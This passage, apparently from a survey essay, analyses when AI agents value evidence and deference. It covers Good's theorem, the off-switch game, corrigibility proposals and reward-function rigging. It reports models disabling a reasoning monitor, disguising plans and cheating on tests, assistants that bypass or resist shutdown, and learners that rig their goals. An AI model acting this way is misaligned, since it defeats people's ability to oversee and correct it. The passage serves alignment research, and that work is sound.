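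They compare the set of functions to a committee to see how such an agent should value looking. One member, Mrs Black, is sure that all the black marbles are in X. If she controlled the later decision, the committee would bet on X and decline on Y, and looking would be worth 1.5 to her. But she doesn't control it, so looking could be worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5 to her, depending on what the committee does with each urn. Not looking is worth 1, which lies inside that range, so she can't rank looking against not looking.

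Bradley and Steele prove that under this rule the agent may always look at free evidence. By Good's theorem, each committee member would do at least as well by looking if that member made the later choice. The committee's possible choices always include the one that member prefers, so no member can be sure that looking is worse. The rule also allows the agent to pay to stay ignorant, but never requires it. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise agents does better than this.

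Bradley and Steele's solution depends on the agent being unable to predict how it will break its own ties, which is a strange requirement for software. A machine that is permitted either to bet or to decline still has to do one of them, and its program will determine which. Suppose the program declines whenever the committee is split, and the machine knows this. Then every member agrees beforehand that looking leads to 0 and not looking leads to 1, so the machine should refuse the evidence. Bradley and Steele accept this conclusion for a committee that knows it will settle disputes by gamma-maximin.

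### Doubt about its own updating

Neth describes an agent who has precise probabilities and maximises expected utility, but isn't certain that she will conditionalize.

The agent, Ann, can bet on the second of two flips of a fair coin. A bet on either side pays 1 if it wins and costs 2 if it loses, so she declines. Seeing the first flip can't help her, because the flips are independent. But Ann assigns probability $\varepsilon$ to committing the gambler's fallacy if she sees it. She would then become 90% sure of tails after heads, or of heads after tails, and take a bet worth −0.5 by her current probabilities. Looking is therefore worth $-\varepsilon/2$.

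In a second version the evidence is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and if the first flip lands heads, Ann's probability for heads on the second should rise to two thirds. She can now make a modest bet, which wins or loses 1, or a reckless one, which wins 2 or loses 10. If she looks and updates properly, she makes the modest bet on whichever side came up, which is worth one third. If she overreacts, she makes the reckless bet, which by her present reckoning is worth −2. Looking is worth

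$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon)-2\varepsilon,$$

which is negative when $\varepsilon$ is above one seventh. (Neth has the overreacting Ann 90% sure, but at exactly 90% the modest and reckless bets are worth the same to her, so she needs to be slightly surer than that.) With a 5% chance of overreacting, Ann should look. With a 25% chance, looking costs her 0.25, and she should refuse.

These cases illustrate a general result. Neth proves that, provided the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is really best, an agent that gives any positive probability to failing to conditionalize, however small, should turn down free evidence before some choice. Doubt of this kind also never makes evidence more valuable. However, the first result shows only that such a choice exists, and an agent with very small doubts might rarely face one with much at stake.

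Neth accepts that Ann ought to conditionalize, but not that she ought to be certain that she will. This responds to a defender of the theorem who might say that Ann's problem is the prospect of being irrational, since rationality requires her to conditionalize. A runner can plan to finish a race and still think they might not. Psychologists have found that people often misjudge evidence in these ways, and Ann may have watched all her friends do it. If she assigned zero probability to failing to conditionalize, she could never come to suspect that she had failed, even after learning that she had taken a drug that causes such failures. The same applies to any physical machine, since it can malfunction.

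This answer seems right. Good's theorem applies to agents who are confident that they will respond to evidence rationally, and few real agents should be that confident. People already avoid some evidence for this reason. Examiners cover the names on exam papers because they expect to give a student's earlier marks too much weight, even though those marks are some evidence of how good the new paper is. A value learner that had noticed itself overreacting to irritable messages would have the same reason not to open one just before an expensive purchase. Neth also notes that a model meant to ensure that AI systems defer to people assumes that information never has negative value.

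If Ann is rational, then declining free information is not in itself irrational, and Neth concludes that critics can't dismiss rival decision theories just because they allow it. This greatly weakens Wakker's argument. But Ann refuses because she might do something she would consider a mistake by any standard she accepts, whereas the risk-weighting assistant expects to apply its own principles correctly and still dislikes the result.

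### Evidence that pushes one way

A Bayesian agent normally can't expect evidence to raise its confidence in something, since the possible rises and falls average out. *The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) describes agents who are certain that they will conditionalize, do so, and can still predict which way their beliefs will move.

Someone is about to enter a room. They are 99% sure that the wall inside is red, and give 1% to its being white under a red light. It will look red either way. According to evidence externalism, people can have evidence about the world itself, such as the fact that a wall is red, as well as evidence about how things look to them. Suppose that vision supplies the evidence "the wall is red" even when the wall is white under a red light. Then this person will conditionalize on "the wall is red" whatever colour it is, and will become certain of it. They can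 choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and a sure payment of 0.995. Before looking, they value the bet at 0.99, so they prefer the sure payment. After looking, they will prefer the bet. By their current estimate that would be the worse choice, so they should choose before they look.

Das gives a second example in which people learn only truths, to answer the objection that a falsehood can't be evidence. The wall is 99% likely to be both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood that someone has smeared with perfume. If it is red sandalwood, the visitor learns both facts and becomes certain. If it is white sandalwood, the visitor learns by smell that it is sandalwood and learns nothing by sight, but can't tell that sight has failed. Since this rules out ordinary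 wood, their confidence in red sandalwood rises to about 99.5%. If it is red ordinary wood, they learn only that it is red, and their confidence rises by the same amount. Their confidence goes up in every case, so someone choosing between a sure 0.9925 and a bet on red sandalwood should again decide before looking.

The trouble comes from an assumption in Good's proof that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence is true. The probability of receiving a piece of evidence then equals the probability that it is true, and the proof uses $p(e)$ for both. In the second example the two probabilities differ, because "The wall is sandalwood" has a 99.5% chance of being true but only a 0.5% chance of being all that the visitor learns. Das proves that whenever an agent's way of updating is bound to raise its confidence in some claim, there is a choice before which it should refuse to look at the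 evidence. One such choice is between a bet that pays 1 unit if the claim is true and a sure payment that lies between the agent's present confidence and the lowest confidence it might end up with.

Evidence can even guarantee a loss. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye retells an example with an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. A distant glance rules out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand points to 1, the viewer learns only that it points to 4, 1 or 2, and so thinks an even number twice as likely as an odd one. Wherever the hand points, the glance makes the wrong answer seem more likely. If bets on "odd" and "even" each win 0.4 or lose 0.6, a viewer who looks will bet on the wrong answer and lose 0.6, while one who doesn't look sensibly bets on neither. The example assumes that the viewer can't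 work out the hand's true position from what they have learned, and some philosophers dispute the principle behind it.

The natural reply to Das is that these agents conditionalize on the wrong thing. On this view, the visitor to the first room should learn only that the wall *looks* red. They already knew it would, so their confidence stays at 99% and looking does no harm. Das answers, first, that people can be wrong even about their own sensations. Someone who expects scalding water from a tap may briefly feel ice-cold water as hot. Second, if all evidence were about appearances, a newborn could learn about the world only by starting out confident that appearances are reliable, and it isn't clear what would justify that confidence.

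These answers are weaker when the agent is a machine. An assistant can keep an exact record of what its owner typed, and its designers already have to give it some initial view of how reliable such messages are. They can therefore have it conditionalize on "the owner typed yes" rather than on "the owner wants the fast train". If they get this wrong, a leading question becomes dangerous. The assistant in the earlier example is 60% sure its owner wants the fast train, and the right train is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If it can also buy a flexible ticket worth 7 in either case, it should. But if it asks a question to which every owner says yes, and records the yes as the fact that the owner wants the fast train, it will become certain and book that train, whose expected value is still only 6. If it can foresee this, it will refuse to ask, and the owner will be better off on average. The reply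 is right that the agent is at fault, but given the fault, avoiding the evidence is sensible.

### Keeping to a plan

All of these agents refuse evidence because of what they would do after seeing it. Ye argues that free evidence keeps its value for a "resolute" agent, one that is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best before it saw the evidence. As in Good's proof, seeing the evidence only adds to the plans an agent can follow, so its best plan can't get worse, as long as it ranks all the plans by the same standard.

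Like Hosiasson's result, the argument also covers a choice between two sources of evidence. Suppose one weather forecast is right 90% of the time and another 80%. Someone with the better forecast can get the same results as someone who follows the worse one, by taking an umbrella with probability 7/8 when the forecast is for rain and 1/8 when it isn't. They will then have an umbrella on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. This shows, without assuming expected utility, that the better forecast makes available everything the worse one does and more.

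The table gives the values that the agents in the earlier examples assign beforehand. Ann has the coin of unknown bias and a 25% chance of overreacting.

| Agent | Doesn't look | Looks, then does what seems best | Looks, and keeps to the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with $r(p)=p^2$ | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Urn bettor using gamma-maximin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann | 0 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| Visitor to the sandalwood wall | 0.9925 | 0.99 | at least 0.9925 |

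Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would keep to such a plan. Once the owner has said yes, the quiet-carriage assistant thinks moving them is worth 0.28, but the plan requires it to do nothing because of a ranking it no longer holds. Many decision theorists think a rational agent should instead predict its later choices and plan around them, as Wakker assumes for the person who learns the die roll and can't fix their later choice in advance. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows what he will want when he hears the Sirens. Campbell-Moore and Salow grant that resolute agents never need to refuse free evidence, but call this a somewhat trivial way to defend the principle. It also doesn't help Ann, who worries that she might not do what she plans.

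Designers can sometimes fix beforehand how a machine will respond to each answer, but a machine that accepts evidence doesn't necessarily use it. The quiet-carriage assistant's best plan is to do nothing whatever the owner says. With that plan fixed, it has no reason to avoid the question, but the owner's answer doesn't affect what it does.

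## An assistant that can ask before it acts: the off-switch game

Most owners expect an assistant to stop if they say no. The best-known argument that a value learner would choose to stop comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper responds to a worry about machines with fixed goals. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

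The off-switch game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the person is $U$. The person knows $U$, but the robot doesn't. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person. It has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the person and yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action, waiting, and doing what the person says. Deferring yields $U$ if the person approves and 0 if the person switches the robot off.

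A rational person approves the action when $U$ is positive and refuses when it is negative. Let $G$ be the average of $U$ with every negative value replaced by 0, and let $L$ be the average loss, with every positive value of $U$ replaced by 0. Acting at once is then worth $G-L$, and deferring is worth $G$, because the person blocks all the losses. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

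$$\Delta = G-\max(G-L,\,0)=\min(G,L).$$

This is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

Neth illustrates the theorem with an example of Russell's. Alice's assistant is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel. It thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If it defers, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40% chance that she rejects the hotel and avoids an average loss of 20.

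Now suppose the assistant is more confident, and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. It should still defer, but it gains only 0.5, because there is a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel, and booking it would then lose her 5 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to Good's theorem. The robot learns from the person's decision whether $U$ is positive. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from that choice, and waiting would be no better than its best other option.

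The robot has reason to defer because it is uncertain about $U$, but making it less certain than its evidence warrants also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value for the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but lowered that value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

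### How many wrong answers deferring can survive

The theorem assumes that Alice always gives the right answer and that the assistant always hears it correctly. Suppose instead that a fraction $e$ of answers come out wrong, so that the assistant sometimes takes a yes for a no or a no for a yes. It then misses a fraction $e$ of the gains and suffers a fraction $e$ of the losses, and deferring is worth

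$$(1-e)\,G-e\,L=G-e\,(G+L).$$

| | Value from −40 to 60 | Value from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Defer, with no errors | 18 | 40.5 |
| Defer, with error rate $e$ | $18-26e$ | $40.5-41e$ |
| Error rate at which deferring stops paying | about 31% | about 1.2% |

When the assistant leans towards booking, deferring is better only while the error rate $e$ is below $L/(G+L)$. As the assistant grows more confident, $L$ shrinks, and a lower error rate is enough to make asking the worse choice. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident assistant should book without asking. If it puts the hotel's value between −1 and 99, one wrong answer in 9,000 is enough to make booking without asking the better choice.

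Better microphones might prevent some errors, but people also lie about what they want, deceive themselves, or slant their answers for strategic reasons. Neth doubts that designers can solve the problem by making the assistant ignore these possibilities, because an assistant that never expects people to mislead it will be bad at many tasks that involve people.

A fixed error rate may be too pessimistic, however, because it makes Alice as likely to turn down a hotel she would love as one she hardly cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the chance of a wrong answer is 50% when $U$ is close to zero and falls towards zero as the stakes grow. If Alice errs this way, the more confident assistant should keep deferring until nearly 8% of her answers are wrong, compared with 1.2% under a fixed error rate.

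When the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of deferring is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the person's probability of approving, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person is more likely to approve better actions. The second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. Deferring therefore makes sense when the robot is very unsure and the person has good judgement. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler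 an off switch.

### Listening without obeying

With a 2% error rate, deferring is worth 39.68 to the more confident assistant, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Now suppose it could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself.

The assistant books the hotel if she says yes. If she says no, it estimates an 84% chance that she really doesn't want the hotel, but it books anyway, because she would lose only 5 on average if she dislikes the hotel and gain 45 if she likes it. It estimates that booking after a no is still worth about 2.8. Since it books whatever she says, asking first is worth 40, the same as not asking.

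So this assistant has no reason to avoid the evidence, as Good's theorem implies, but it does have a reason not to defer. Deferring gives it information but removes the option of booking the hotel after Alice says no. Good's theorem covers only evidence that leaves the options unchanged, so it supports listening to Alice but doesn't generally support obeying her.

This is the second of Neth's two objections to the off-switch game. The first is that AI agents may not value learning at all, for instance because they doubt that they will update correctly. The second is harder to answer because it applies even to an agent that meets every condition of Good's theorem.

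The arithmetic sharpens the objection, because deferring beats booking at exactly the error rates where a no from Alice would change the assistant's mind. Below 1.2%, it would take a no as sufficient evidence that booking is a bad idea, so it loses nothing by agreeing in advance to obey. Above 1.2%, agreeing to obey would sometimes force it to do what it considers the worse thing, so it refuses.

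One could argue that a helpful assistant ought to behave this way, because if its beliefs are reasonable, Alice is better off on average when it books. Neth accepts this, but points out that the off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't specify what people want, and they are unlikely to be better at specifying an assistant's initial beliefs about what people want. If the hotel would actually leave Alice 40 worse off, an assistant that starts out certain she can't lose more than 10 will never learn this from her refusal, however firm it is.

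The stakes could be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant could go ahead without asking if it were confident enough in the plan and thought people might give misleading answers. Deferring nearly every time isn't enough to guarantee safety, and Neth sees no good reason to assume that failures to defer would be rare, since misleading answers are common. The objection defeats the guarantee, but how often a real system would refuse to defer depends on how confident it is and what mistakes it expects, and the game leaves both open.

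### Another source of the same information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a further limitation in their conclusion. The robot in their game can learn about $U$ only from what the person does with the switch. They say that a robot with other sources of information about $U$ might have an incentive to "disable its off switch, learn that information, and then decide".

Suppose Alice keeps a diary that records exactly how much she would value the hotel. The more confident assistant can get 40.5 by reading the diary and deciding for itself. It would get the same by deferring to Alice if she never erred, but only 39.68 if she erred 2% of the time. Once it has read the diary, it knows what she wants, so any answer from her that disagrees with its decision must be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot is certain of $U$, deferring is optimal only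 if the person always decides rationally.

This assistant seeks evidence about its objective but prefers to get that evidence from a source that can't stop it.

If an assistant defers only because it is uncertain, its reason to defer will weaken as it learns. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Years of conversations could teach an assistant nearly as much as a diary. This could lead to the case described in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), where an agent treats its goal as settled, sees no value in being corrected, and so gains from making people less likely to overrule it. This holds even if its goal is human welfare, since it can reduce the chance of being overruled without harming anyone. Clark agrees that, under the conditions of the off-switch game, an agent that is really uncertain of its goal would prefer to defer.

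### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the hotel example, Alice knows everything relevant, but real assistants often know things their owners don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private information and keeps the other conditions favourable: the person is rational, asking carries no penalty, nobody mishears anything, and both players want the same result.

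In their main example, someone wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The assistant has some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

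| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to answer without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. Always asking is worth 1 overall.

The assistant can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking, since legacy code can at worst fail harmlessly. The person gives the same answers as before, and the policy is worth 1.75. The person can now also infer from being asked that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues show that this policy is the best possible, so a helpful assistant with a perfectly rational owner sometimes bypasses the off switch.

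They also prove that if one player's information adds nothing to the other's, the better-informed player can make every decision. As in the original game, an assistant can therefore always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, even if neither knows everything that matters. It never needs to defer to a person who knows nothing beyond what it already knows.

These results might suggest that giving the person more information will make the assistant defer more, but it can have the opposite effect. In a second version of the example there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

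| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. The person agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which is worth 1. If the person can see the whole number, they can also agree on version 1.1, where code B gains 3, and still refuse on version 1.0, where code B loses 5. But refusing on version 1.0 forgoes a gain of 1 when the code is A. So the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which raises the value from 1 to 1.33.

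Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that fixes bugs and sometimes introduces new ones. If it can tell whether there are "some" bugs or "many", it should ask first when there are some and fix them without asking when there are many. If it can't tell, it should fix them without asking in both cases.

If the assistant can send the person enough different messages to report everything it sees, it can always defer. If it has too few, giving it one more can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct an example in which the assistant may find itself in any of three situations. Two are rare, and in each of them the right decision depends heavily on what the person knows. The third is common, and in that one acting is usually fine. An assistant that can't send informative messages should ask in all three. With two messages,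 it can report which of the rare situations has arisen and act alone in the common one. With three, it can report every situation and go back to always asking. If each rare situation has a probability of 5%, adding the second message cuts the proportion of cases in which the assistant asks from 100% to 10%. With the payoffs that Garber and colleagues print, always asking does equally well when there are two messages, but a slight increase in one payoff makes always asking the worse plan, so the example still shows that an extra message can reduce deference.

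In all of these examples, the person benefits when the assistant acts alone. But Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may leave out things the person cares about, and an assistant that bypasses the switch to maximise those payoffs could then do harm. They leave open whether situations like these are common in practice.

Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less even when the person ignores what the assistant's decision to ask reveals. But when the person ignores this, giving them more information can also make the outcome worse, so the assistant could gain by keeping them less informed.

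### Making deference part of the goal

All these difficulties arise because the assistant defers only when it expects deferring to produce better results. Several researchers have proposed giving it a separate reason to accept correction. An agent that lets people correct it or switch it off is called corrigible.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the assistant's single objective with five, in order of priority: defer, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task well. The assistant's total utility is a weighted sum of its scores on the five. For deference, it scores +1 if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off. The weights are far enough apart that no possible gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

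Suppose the more confident hotel assistant with a 2% error rate gives deference a weight of 100 and the task a weight of 1, leaving out the three middle objectives. Deferring is then worth $100+39.68$ and booking at once is worth $-100+40$, so the assistant defers whatever it believes about Alice or her reliability. Nayebi points out that private information doesn't change this either. In the file-deletion game, always asking is worth only 1 if the assistant can't explain itself. But Nayebi's assistant can send truthful messages. If it tells the person which code it has, the person can choose correctly every time, and asking is worth 2.

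The drawback is that the assistant asks before every action, however trivial. The proof also assumes that the five scores are known, but in practice developers would have to train a system to estimate them. Nayebi shows that in a single round the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to the errors in those estimates. To show that people benefit overall, Nayebi also assumes that the person switches the assistant off whenever its action looks harmful, and that switching it off does no harm on average. These guarantees do not cover a system that someone has tampered with, and Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave.

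Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, but under very restrictive conditions, which can hold only if the assistant values each round less than a tenth as much as the one before. The limit on the probability of failure then loosens more than tenfold with each extra round, so it soon becomes useless.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain why giving obedience a fixed weight can fail over time. Suppose obeying a shutdown instruction earns a fixed bonus. If ignoring the instruction lets the assistant finish enough further tasks, their combined value will eventually exceed the bonus. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction "lexical" priority, which means the assistant first compares its options by whether they comply, and considers the task only to break ties. The same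 rule stops it from switching itself off when the person wants it to continue, because compliance then means staying on.

This solution assumes that people give shutdown instructions without error, even if they make mistakes about everything else. That is plausible for a clear command like "stop". But lexical priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot with an absolute rule against killing, which might refuse to drive because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. For the same reason, an assistant that puts compliance first would give up any amount of useful work to make compliance even slightly more likely. Benavoli and colleagues argue that shutdown is easier to handle than most rules because people can prepare for it, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

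The rest of their paper keeps the original reason for deferring and looks at how the assistant learns what people want. They treat the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. Here the message is a set of the person's past choices. The assistant uses it to estimate the person's utility function, and then acts, does nothing or defers. Deferring is always optimal if the assistant is uncertain and the person is rational, and never optimal if the assistant has no uncertainty and the person sometimes errs. They ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 imperfect choices. A version that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility function never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

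They also argue that the usual way of collecting people's choices can make a rational person look unreliable. Suppose Alice cares about both comfort and the environment, and can't say whether a luxurious hotel is better or worse than a green one. If a survey forces her to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will treat this as error, and if it is also certain of what she wants, it will never defer to her.

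Benavoli and colleagues would let Alice answer that she can't compare the two. The assistant then learns a separate utility function for each thing she cares about. On one version of their rule, it ranks one option above another only if the first is better according to every function. If Alice is rational, no option ranks above deferring. This is weaker than the original theorem, because there may be no option that ranks above acting alone either. The assistant may defer but doesn't have to, much as Bradley and Steele's committee may always look at free evidence but may also pay to avoid it. Benavoli and colleagues have the assistant take no action when it can't rank its options.

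*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts with an agent that has almost any goal, whether or not it is uncertain about that goal, and changes the goal so that the agent has no reason to resist correction. Suppose an assistant's fixed goal is to get Alice into the hotel, which is worth 40 to it, and there is a 20% chance that she will try to cancel. If the assistant had to accept the cancellation, booking would be worth 32. Blocking her cancel button would reduce the value of getting her into the hotel by 1, leaving 39, so the assistant blocks it.

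Hudson first lets the assistant ignore cancellations without losing any reward. The assistant then has no reason to give up reward to block the button, but it will ignore Alice's cancellations. Hudson then replaces its goal with one that rewards each action by the amount the assistant predicts it would have earned under the old goal if the assistant ignored cancellations, whether or not it actually ignores them. Finally, Hudson adds a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting cancellations.

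| | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Book and ignore any cancellation | 40 | 40 |
| Book and accept any cancellation | 32 | 40.1 |
| Block the button, then book and accept | 39 | 39.1 |

The best option is now to book the hotel and let Alice cancel. The assistant gets this reward as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal from future changes. Blocking the button must carry some penalty, however small, because otherwise the assistant would be indifferent between blocking it and leaving it alone.

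Hudson tested the method in simple grid worlds. In one, an agent earned rewards for picking fruit, and a supervisor would correct it if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. An agent that received a large reward for accepting corrections often passed up ripe fruit to pick unripe fruit under supervision, so that it would be corrected. An agent with the transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour, which was to pick fruit as usual and accept any correction.

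Hudson also tried the method on three language models, using coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating on the tests. A monitor read each model's reasoning and would shut the model down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt instead gave them the transformed version of the goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and they tried to disguise their reasoning 0.1% of the time, down from 17%. These results show that models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it. Hudson expects training to instil the goal more robustly, but has not yet tested this.

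The models with the transformed goal still tried to cheat 92% of the time, about as often as before. The transformation is meant to change only resistance to correction, so a bad goal stays bad until someone corrects it. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which asks to find out whether its plan is good, Hudson's agent has no reason to ask for corrections. It accepts them, but people have to notice its mistakes themselves.

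## A learner that chooses whom to ask about its goal

In the earlier examples, the owner already prefers either the fast train or the slow one when the assistant asks, and asking is useful because the answer is evidence of that preference. Designers could instead give a machine the simpler rule of asking a person what its goal should be and then pursuing whatever goal they name. Under this rule the answer creates the goal, so a machine that can choose whom to ask can choose its own goal.

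Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study machines of this kind, which learn a reward function while maximising it. Most systems that learn a reward function learn it first and maximise it later. Doing both at once lets a person who sees the machine exploiting a loophole correct the reward function. But the machine can also influence that person's feedback to get a higher reward. The paper mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so it has a reason to tell the user the password.

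### A child asks a parent

A child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. Each career has its own reward function, $R_B$ for banking and $R_D$ for medicine. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child will get a reward of 10 if its goal is $R_B$ and 1 if its goal is $R_D$. The child asks one parent, who names a career, and the answer permanently sets the child's goal.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ that it gives to each reward function $R$ after each complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The learner knows this rule in advance. It picks the policy $\pi$, or plan of action, that has the highest value

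$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h),$$

where $\xi$ stands for its initial beliefs about its environment, in this case about what each parent would say. The formula scores each history by the reward function that the same history produces. If asking the mother leads to $R_B$, the child judges the decision to ask her by a banker's standards.

Whether this causes trouble depends on what the child believes about the parents. There is no trouble if the process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the goal depends only on facts the learner can't change. Its history then matters only as evidence about those facts. Formally, some rule $\eta$ must assign probabilities to the reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, so that for every history

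$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

A weaker property is that the learner can't change its goal on average. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function it leads to,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and from any point part-way through. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the learner can push the expected result towards a goal it prefers. The child's rule is the same throughout, but it can have any of these properties:

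| What the child believes | Average goal if they ask the mother | Average goal if they ask the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | unriggable, but not uninfluenceable |
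| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | riggable |

If the parents agree, the child can learn the same fact from either one. No such fact exists if their answers are independent. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child becomes certain of $R_B$ if it asks the mother and of $R_D$ if it asks the father, so both would have to be the right goal in the same family.

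### What the learners did

Armstrong and colleagues built a version of this example on a four-by-three grid. Money is one square north of the learner and is worth 10 under $R_B$. A stethoscope is one square south and is worth 1 under $R_D$. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both functions. The first parent the learner visits sets its goal. If it visits neither, its goal remains an equal mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$.

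The researchers trained each learner 1,000 times with Q-learning, a standard method in which a program estimates by trial and error how good each move is from each position. They judged the results against a correct goal, which they took to be whatever the mother would say. They also trained a "counterfactual" learner, whose goal is what the mother would say, whether or not the learner visits her.

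| Parents' answers | What the standard learner does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
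| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother always says "banker", the standard learner walks to her and back before collecting the money, which takes five moves instead of one. It can predict her answer, but its goal becomes $R_B$ only once it has asked. The counterfactual learner goes straight to the money.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard learner doesn't ask. If it visited the father and then fetched the stethoscope, it would get 0.7. If it asks nobody, its goal is still half $R_B$, so it gets half of 10, minus 0.1 for one move, which is 4.9. By the mother's standard, what it collects is worthless and it loses 0.1 for the move.

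When the parents' answers are independent, the learner asks the father because he is closer. Half the time he and the mother agree, and the learner gets 9.7 or 0.7. The other half of the time it fetches the wrong thing and gets −0.3, so the average is 2.45. The father's answer carries no information about the mother's, and following it is much worse than taking the money without asking anyone, which has a true value of 4.9. But this comparison depends on Armstrong and colleagues' decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's instead, the same behaviour would have averaged the full 5.2.

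### Why the refusal is no exception to Good's theorem

The learner that takes the money without asking seems to turn down useful evidence that takes little effort to get. It maximises expected utility and updates correctly, so by Good's theorem it should never gain by refusing the evidence, except by saving itself the walk.

The theorem doesn't apply, because the parent's answer isn't evidence about the learner's goal. If it were, "doctor" would reliably indicate that $R_D$ was already the right goal, and a learner certain that the parents would say "doctor" would be certain of $R_D$ before asking. It would fetch the stethoscope at once for 0.9, as the counterfactual learner does, and would gain or lose nothing by hearing the answer. The actual learner gives $R_D$ a weight of 50% and knows that asking would raise this to 100%, but a Bayesian can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a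 known direction. Das's visitor to the sandalwood wall also foresees a rise in confidence, but the visitor can be wrong about the wall's colour, and in this example there is no corresponding fact for the learner to be wrong about.

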